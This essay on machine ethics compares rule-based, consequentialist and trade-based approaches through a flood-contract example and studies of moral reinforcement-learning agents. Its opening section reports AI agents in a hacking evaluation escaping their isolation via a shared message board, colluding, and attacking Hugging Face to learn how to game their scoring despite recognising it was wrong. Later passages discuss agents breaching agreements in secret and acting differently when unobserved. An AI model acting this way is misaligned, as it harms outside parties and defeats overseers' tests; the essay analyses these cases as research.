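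### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated in a way that harmed an outsider. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, and roughly 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

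Many of the agents had tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and they wanted a way to get a passing score anyway. They hoped Hugging Face's data would reveal how the automatic scoring worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

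Some went further and ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own chances. Some agents looked for others with little time left on their tasks and pressed them to volunteer. One told an agent that it had no score left to lose and that its help would save hundreds. The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment without getting in each other's way, but sometimes the rules failed and conflict followed.

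This is good evidence that agents can be considerate towards one another and still do serious harm to a third party. Hugging Face had no place on the board and nothing to offer there, and most of the agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was wrong. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that cooperation among AIs will by itself make them safe for everyone else.

It is much weaker evidence about reciprocity. The agents shared a goal, since a general way to cheat would have helped all of them, so many could have joined for their own benefit without expecting anyone to return a favour. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary published under the same title, reports that the reason the agents gave most often was to learn how to trick the scoring. The agents that sacrificed their own tasks fit direct reciprocity even less well, because an agent whose run is about to end can't receive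 a favour in return. Some of them also believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose.

Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and Greenblatt estimates that a second model accounted for only about 5% of it, so the peers were not strangers with separate interests. Copies of one model may help each other because they reason alike, or because training gave them all the same habit of helping. Traders that belong to rival owners might behave quite differently.

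The investigation could not settle such questions. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They couldn't run the main model themselves, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by putting agents from different developers on a shared board in a closed simulation and varying whether agents that helped could expect anything in return. If they helped just as much when they could expect nothing, reciprocity would not be the cause, and threatening to exclude them from future exchanges would probably do little to protect outsiders.

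## Comparison with rule-based and consequentialist machine ethics

Rule-based and consequentialist machine ethics cover people outside the exchange more easily than a trade-based ethics does, because neither depends on what those people have to offer. A rule against breaking into other people's computers would have protected Hugging Face if the agents had obeyed it, and so would a concern for everyone's welfare. However, both approaches are hard to build into a machine.

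### Duties and prohibitions in a machine

The best-known rules for machines come from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The first of his Three Laws of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey human orders unless that breaks the first law, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, points out that most of the stories in *I, Robot* are about the laws' unintended consequences.

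Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, lets programmers write rules more precisely. If O(*p*) means that *p* is obligatory, then *p* is forbidden when O(not *p*) is true and permitted when O(not *p*) is false. *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (Nallur and Collier, 2019) describes several systems of this general kind. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues built "governors" that try to prove from a code of ethics that an action is at least permissible. Louise Dennis and colleagues used model checking to ensure that no plan the machine chose would lead to a morally repugnant state. Model checking takes a lot of computing and may not work well in changing circumstances.

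Contradictions are a serious problem for such systems. Suppose a program has promised the same machine to two customers for the same hour. It is obliged to serve each customer but can't serve both. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the program could "prove" that any act is permitted. Designers can avoid this by ranking the duties, as Asimov did and as Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier do with ethical principles, but then they have to foresee which duty should take priority.

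A program also has to recognise when a rule applies. A military robot with a rule against attacking non-combatants still has to identify them, and Kuipers thinks concepts like "non-combatant" are harder to specify than the logic of the rules that use them.

Companies that build language models now write much of the models' guidance in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, so users can't override its most basic rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models contains a few absolute prohibitions and leaves most other decisions to the model's judgement. Both documents mix rules with the weighing of harms and benefits. Writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

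### Maximising expected welfare

A consequentialist machine predicts the possible results of each action open to it. It multiplies the value of each result by its probability, adds these up, and chooses the action with the highest total:

expected value of an action = sum of (probability of each result × value of that result).

A selfish machine can use the same formula, but a consequentialist machine, in the sense used here, counts everyone's gains and losses, not only its own. According to Kuipers, game theory allows for this, but programmers usually set the value to the agent's own expected reward because broader measures are hard to implement.

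The sum is quick to calculate, but deciding what to put in it is slow. Kuipers compares the task to decision analysis in medicine, where experts list the possible outcomes, search the literature for probabilities and interview patients about how much each outcome matters to them. They then check whether small errors in the estimates would change the answer. These steps take too long to carry out when a car is about to hit someone.

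Maximising everyone's welfare can also demand too much of people or permit too much harm. It would require a parent to spend money on distant strangers who would gain 50 units of welfare rather than on their own child, who would gain 10. It can also justify doing something terrible to one person if enough others benefit.

### One contract under three approaches

Suppose a trader, B, has paid A in advance to run a job worth 20 to B. A knows nothing about B and will never meet B again. Before starting, A learns that it could use the same machines to produce a flood forecast for a nearby town. The forecast has a 50% chance of preventing damage worth 1,000, and the town would pay A a fee of 2. A can't do both. If A drops B's job, B will assume the machines failed, and nobody will ever find out the truth.

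A rule-based machine with a strict duty to keep contracts runs B's job. A machine following Asimov's laws would instead have to produce the forecast if the flood might injure anyone, because the law against allowing harm outranks orders. The rule-based approach therefore gives no single answer until someone has chosen and ranked the rules.

A consequentialist machine weighs the town's expected benefit of 500 against B's loss of 20 and breaks the contract, because the expected net gain is 480. It would do the same as long as the forecast had more than a 2% chance of preventing the damage.

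A purely self-interested trader also breaks the contract, but its only reason is the fee of 2. It would do so even if the forecast were useless to the town, and without a fee it would have no reason to make the forecast. A constrained maximizer runs B's job because B has already done its part by paying.

If other traders will find out, the strict rule-follower does the same as before, but the self-interested trader keeps the contract if its future business is worth more than 2. It might still make the forecast if the townspeople were good customers who would reward it. Under Hertling's guidelines, breaking the contract would lower a trader's trustworthiness and making the forecast would raise its contribution, so its standing would depend on how the other traders weighed the two.

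The consequentialist may also decide differently. If news of the breach made traders stop paying in advance, and this destroyed trades worth 600, breaking the contract would do more harm than good. It should break the contract only if the chance of discovery is below 480/600, or 80%. An agent that cares about everyone can therefore have as much reason to hide a breach as a selfish agent.

Consequentialists can reply that a machine should choose the policy with the best results instead of judging each act separately. Suppose 1,000 traders would each make one contract with A, each contract creates a surplus of 2, and one emergency like the flood arises. If more than 240 traders would stay away because they know A breaks contracts in emergencies, the lost surplus would exceed the 480 gained, and always keeping contracts would be the better policy. But when the emergency comes, A could still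 do more good by secretly breaking a contract, which is the problem Parfit raised for Gauthier's useful dispositions.

| | Rule-based | Consequentialist | Trade-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it requires** | Obeying stated duties and prohibitions | Choosing the best expected result for everyone affected | Keeping agreements and not attacking worthwhile partners |
| **Whom it protects** | Anyone the rules cover | Everyone whose welfare counts, though it may sacrifice some for others | Partners with something to offer, and those they care about |
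| **When unobserved** | Acts as it would when observed | Breaks an agreement if the total benefit is large enough | Cheats if this pays, unless it is a constrained maximizer |
| **Typical failure** | Follows a rule that does harm, or has rules that conflict | Harms a few people for the benefit of many, or predicts badly | Exploits or neglects those with nothing to trade |

### Ethics as a support for trust

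Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, sees ethics as one of the ways a society encourages its members to deserve one another's trust. He argues that members can cooperate only if they trust one another, and that a society gains resources when they cooperate. People usually think of ethics as the foundation of good behaviour, and of trust as our reliance on that behaviour.

His simplest example is driving on the right. If people could drive anywhere on the road, everyone would have to go slowly and there would still be accidents. A rule that nearly everyone follows makes travel faster and safer. Norms against killing and stealing similarly save resources, because people spend less on guarding themselves. Drivers don't need to make agreements with each other to benefit from the rule, so his account covers more than exchange, but it still explains ethics by its benefits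 to a cooperating group.

Kuipers thinks individual utility maximisation, where each agent maximises its own reward, undermines trust. A selfish maximiser looks for its partners' weak points and exploits them. When all agents do this, they lose even the gains that tempted them to cheat.

Kuipers blames the description of the problem. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma in *Trust and Cooperation*, each prisoner gets one year if both stay silent and three if both testify. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other gets four years. Each year in prison counts as −1. Kuipers adds 1 to a prisoner's score for staying silent, as a reward for being trustworthy, and subtracts 1 for testifying. Staying silent then scores higher than testifying whether the partner stays silent (−1 + 1 = 0 against 0 − 1 = −1) or testifies (−4 + 1 = −3 against −3 − 1 = −4).

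Whether the fix works depends on the payoffs. In a shorter essay in *AI and Society*, Kuipers uses a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and cheating a cooperator gives 5. The same bonus and penalty would only produce a tie in that game, since 3 + 1 and 5 − 1 both equal 4. He acknowledges that the method is sensitive to these values. If B could save 25 by not filling an order, the bonus and penalty would have to total more than 25.

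Some critics object that a model should count only objective things, such as money or years in prison, and leave out character. *Trust and Cooperation* answers with the example of poker, where good players have to judge whether an opponent is willing and able to bluff. The example gives a good reason to estimate other people's characters but a weaker reason to value one's own honesty, because an expert at spotting bluffs can still profit by bluffing.

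Kuipers also considers the usual attempt to explain cooperation through repeated games, but he calls its results fragile and thinks it relies on implausible assumptions about what agents can remember and work out. Cooperation does collapse when both sides know which round is last, which supports him. But his own solution builds in the motive that Gauthier tried to derive from self-interest. A developer can build that motive into an artificial agent, but the Foole would ask why he should care about the extra point.

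In *Trust and Cooperation*, Kuipers discusses work by Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues, who looked at descriptions of 60 societies and found that people almost always regarded certain cooperative behaviours as good. But he accepts the philosopher Allen Buchanan's warning against concluding that morality is nothing more than cooperation. He explains duties to elderly and disabled people by arguing that members of a community take useful risks, such as joining a dangerous hunt, if they trust the community to look after them later. This is close to the insurance arguments for including people who can't contribute and, like them, has difficulty explaining duties to anyone who was never a member.

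### The Deadly Dilemma

Suppose a self-driving car can either hit a pedestrian or crash and harm its passengers. Kuipers calls this the Deadly Dilemma. If the car would kill the pedestrian, the public has little reason to allow it on the roads. If it would harm its passengers, few people will want to buy it.

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people to choose between victims in such cases, and its researchers used the answers to estimate how much weight people give to features such as age and social class. Kuipers argues in *Trust and Cooperation* that the experiment starts too late, because a good driver would have slowed down earlier, when the road narrowed or parked cars began to block the view. He calls this earlier moment the "upstream decision point". For example, if a car needs 30 metres to brake from 50 kilometres an hour but only 20 metres of road are visible, slowing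 to about 41 kilometres an hour would let it stop within that distance, ignoring reaction time.

The car can learn to do this from near misses, which are far more common than true dilemmas. A ball rolling into the street is harmless, but a child may be running after it. A car that keeps stopping in time gives people evidence that they can trust it, while its answer to a hypothetical crash gives them very little.

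This is sensible design advice, but it doesn't remove the dilemma. Brakes can fail even on a car that has driven carefully, and its software will then respond in some way, even if nobody planned the response. Kuipers accepts that the only option then is the lesser of two evils. Deciding how much to slow down also means weighing a small delay for many people against a small risk of death for a few, which is a consequentialist calculation.

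The same approach works well for the flood forecast. A and B could have agreed in their contract that A may drop the job in an emergency if it pays B 25. B would lose a job worth 20 and receive 25. The town could raise its fee to 30, since the forecast is worth 500 to it on average. A could then make the forecast without breaking its word, and the rule-follower, the consequentialist and the selfish trader would all do so.

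### Fast rules and slow reflection

Kuipers wants machines to combine several ethical approaches because no single approach lets them decide quickly when they must, handle a world too complicated for a short list of rules, and keep learning.

He adds virtue ethics, which holds that people become good through practice, as a carpenter becomes skilled. A machine could do this through case-based reasoning, storing cases that each consist of a situation, an action, the result and a judgement of whether it was good or bad. If two people are in conflict, the machine might retrieve one case where a fight ended in a killing and another where an argument ended in agreement. It would then steer towards the second. A rule is a case with nearly all the detail removed, so "do not kill" would match many more situations than the story of one killing but distinguish less well between them.

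In an emergency, the machine acts on the rule or case that fits best. Afterwards it has time to work out whether the results were good for everyone, and stores the answer as a new case. Over longer periods it turns groups of similar cases into new rules. The machine must also explain its decisions to others, who can correct it or learn from it.

The slow review could gradually weaken the rules. If A broke its contract to make the forecast and later judged the result good, it would be more likely to break the next one. Each breach might look justified, even if together they made A a partner nobody could rely on. The review would have to include the damage to trust, which is hard to see in any single case and easy to leave out when the breach was secret.

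### Which partners people trust

In five studies published in 2016, the psychologists Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett examined what people think of others who would or wouldn't kill one person to save several. Participants generally saw those who refused as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and trusted them more in economic games. The researchers suggested that moral intuitions about absolute duties may have spread because people who express them get chosen as partners.

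A trader has good reason to prefer a rule-following partner to a consequentialist one. Suppose trader B gains 10 from a deal if its partner delivers and loses 20 if it doesn't. Suppose also that a rule-follower always delivers, while a consequentialist fails to deliver in one deal out of ten because it finds a better use for B's money. The deal is then worth 10 to B with the rule-follower and 7 on average with the consequentialist, so B should be willing to pay the rule-follower up to 3 more.

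People seem to hold machines to a different standard. Kuipers cites a study by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people judged decisions in similar dilemmas. They blamed robots for not sacrificing one person to save more, and blamed humans for doing it. Simon Myers and Everett later studied artificial moral advisers, which are AI systems designed to help people make ethical decisions. People expected these advisers to be more utilitarian than human advisers but trusted them less, and they distrusted utilitarian advice from either.

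If machines that follow rules win more business, a market could encourage rule-based ethics even though its customers care only about their own deals. But customers can see what an agent claims about its ethics more easily than they can predict what it will do. A consequentialist agent that could do more good with more customers would have a reason to claim that it never breaks a promise, even if it would break one to do more good.

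### Agents trained with moral rewards

*Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) tested what happens when agents with different ethics meet. The agents were simple programs that started with no strategy and learned from rewards. Each pair played 100 runs of a game, with 10,000 rounds per run. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent got 3 points if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and the other got 1.

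The selfish agent's reward was its own points. The others had rewards based on a moral theory:

| Agent | Reward in each round | Against a selfish agent | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | Both defect | Both defect |
| Utilitarian | Both agents' points added together | Gets exploited | Both cooperate |
| Duty-based | −5 for defecting after the other cooperated, otherwise 0 | Gets exploited | Both cooperate |
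| Equality | Higher when the two scores are closer | Both defect | Both defect in half the runs |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating | Gets exploited | Both cooperate |
| Mixed | Half equality, half kindness | Gets exploited | Both cooperate |

The utilitarian agent can be exploited because it maximizes the two players' combined points. If its partner defects, cooperating produces a total of 1 + 4 = 5, while defecting produces 2 + 2 = 4, so the agent cooperates even though it receives only 1 of the 5 points.

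The duty-based agent's behaviour is harder to explain. Its rule forbids it to defect against a partner that has just cooperated, which is half of direct reciprocity, but doesn't require it to defect against one that has just defected. The agent keeps cooperating with a partner that always defects, though in that case cooperating and defecting both score 0 under the published formula. Its cooperation may therefore depend on how the program breaks ties, and is weak evidence about duties in general.

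The equality reward is the same whether both agents get 3 or both get 2, because their payoffs are equal in either case. Agents with this reward defended themselves against selfish partners, but also exploited the other moral agents in 15% to 20% of runs. With much longer training, they slowly learned to cooperate fully.

Even the selfish agent sometimes cooperated in Chicken and the stag hunt. It exploited most of the moral agents in a little over half the runs of Chicken, compared with every run of the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, where nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, the selfish agent and most of the moral agents cooperated with each other more than 55% of the time.

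Tennant and colleagues describe their agents as very simplified versions of the theories. The agents also couldn't leave a bad partner, and leaving is the main protection in a trade-based ethics. Tennant and colleagues expect that utilitarian agents would mostly end up with other cooperators if they could choose, because a cooperating pair earns 6 and a pair with one cheat earns only 5. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) found that, in mixed populations, some kinds of moral agent could steer selfish agents towards cooperation. Moral agents therefore need not end up exploited as they were in fixed pairs.

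Researchers have begun to train language models in similar ways. *MoralReason* (2025) used rewards to shift a model towards one moral theory, then tested it on dilemmas unlike those in its training. Duty-based training raised the model's score for duty-based answers from 0.21 to 0.66. Utilitarian training also worked, but training for virtue ethics was less successful.

An agent that answers a moral dilemma well may still act differently when it has something to lose. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) had language models play repeated games framed as decisions about privacy, green production or honest reporting under a contract. Some agents also risked not surviving. The agents behaved more or less morally depending on the game, the moral framing and the threat to their survival. Every model cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a game about paying into a common fund, perhaps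 partly because the fund allowed small contributions. An agent that treated honesty as a duty would be less sensitive to such details.

*A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant et al., 2025) proposes combining fixed moral rewards with rewards learned from users' preferences. People could inspect the fixed rewards, and the learned rewards would let the model adapt to different users. The order of priority between the two would matter, because a user might prefer an agent that cheats on their behalf.

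### Ethics reached by agreement

Nallur and Collier question whether designers should choose a machine's ethics at all. They note that most projects imagine one machine dealing with one person. But in a care home, several robots from different makers might look after the same residents, and the combined result could be bad even if each robot followed its own rules. For instance, each robot might leave an alarm to the others because its rules prohibit interrupting a task.

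One proposal is for agents to work out a code of conduct through repeated dealings. The idea draws on David Hume's view that people learn what is right from one another's approval and disapproval, and on Gauthier's argument that rational agents can agree to restrain themselves. Agents would play a series of different games, such as 100 rounds of one game followed by 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each could predict the consequences of its actions, recognise others from one game to the next, and propose rules that the others could accept or reject. Agents that did well would survive and adapt. A code that most agents still followed at the end of a tournament would count as the ethics of their society.

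The robots in the care home might agree that the nearest one answers an alarm. No designer would have to predict every situation, and the robots could change the rule when a new robot arrived. Nallur and Collier think designers' rules remain suitable where ethicists agree on the right behaviour and the patterns of interaction are well known.

The proposal was a work in progress with no experimental results. It assumes that an agent will follow any code it has accepted, although getting self-interested agents to keep their agreements is the hardest part of the problem. The negotiated code would partly reflect each agent's bargaining power, so a robot that others depended on could get a code that suited its maker.

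The residents have no vote either, so the robots could agree to ignore alarms at night because this would save them all effort. Nallur and Collier recognise that agents might agree on something humans find unacceptable, and suggest restricting in advance which codes can evolve. This seems necessary, but it brings back rules chosen by a designer, at least for the most important cases.

### A rival theory or a way of enforcing the others

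Trade-based ethics competes with rule-based and consequentialist ethics when it is used to explain what agents owe one another and why. As a complete theory, it gives the weakest reasons of the three against cheating in secret and against harming people who have nothing to offer.

Reputation is more useful for enforcing standards that have some other justification. Traders can refuse to deal with agents that break a rule or do too little for people in need. Refusal works without a court, and it would protect the moral agents in Tennant and colleagues' games from repeatedly losing to a selfish partner. A duty to keep one's own promises doesn't cover how to treat others who break theirs, so a rule-based machine needs some policy of this kind.

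However, refusing to deal with an agent enforces whatever standard the traders hold. In the flood case, traders in one market might shun A for abandoning B, while traders in another might shun it for abandoning the town. The traders need some other reason to prefer one standard over another.

Some duties come from exchange itself. A rule to keep agreements lets the parties decide what they owe each other, and their bargain may match their wishes better than a designer's rule would. This works best with limits on what they can agree to, such as a ban on harming people outside the deal.

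If an agent learns a rule only through enforcement, by gaining and losing business, it will also learn to break the rule whenever the chance of discovery is low enough. A developer who wants the agent to keep the rule in private would need to reward honesty in training even where other traders would not have noticed cheating, and then test the agent in situations where it appears to be unobserved.
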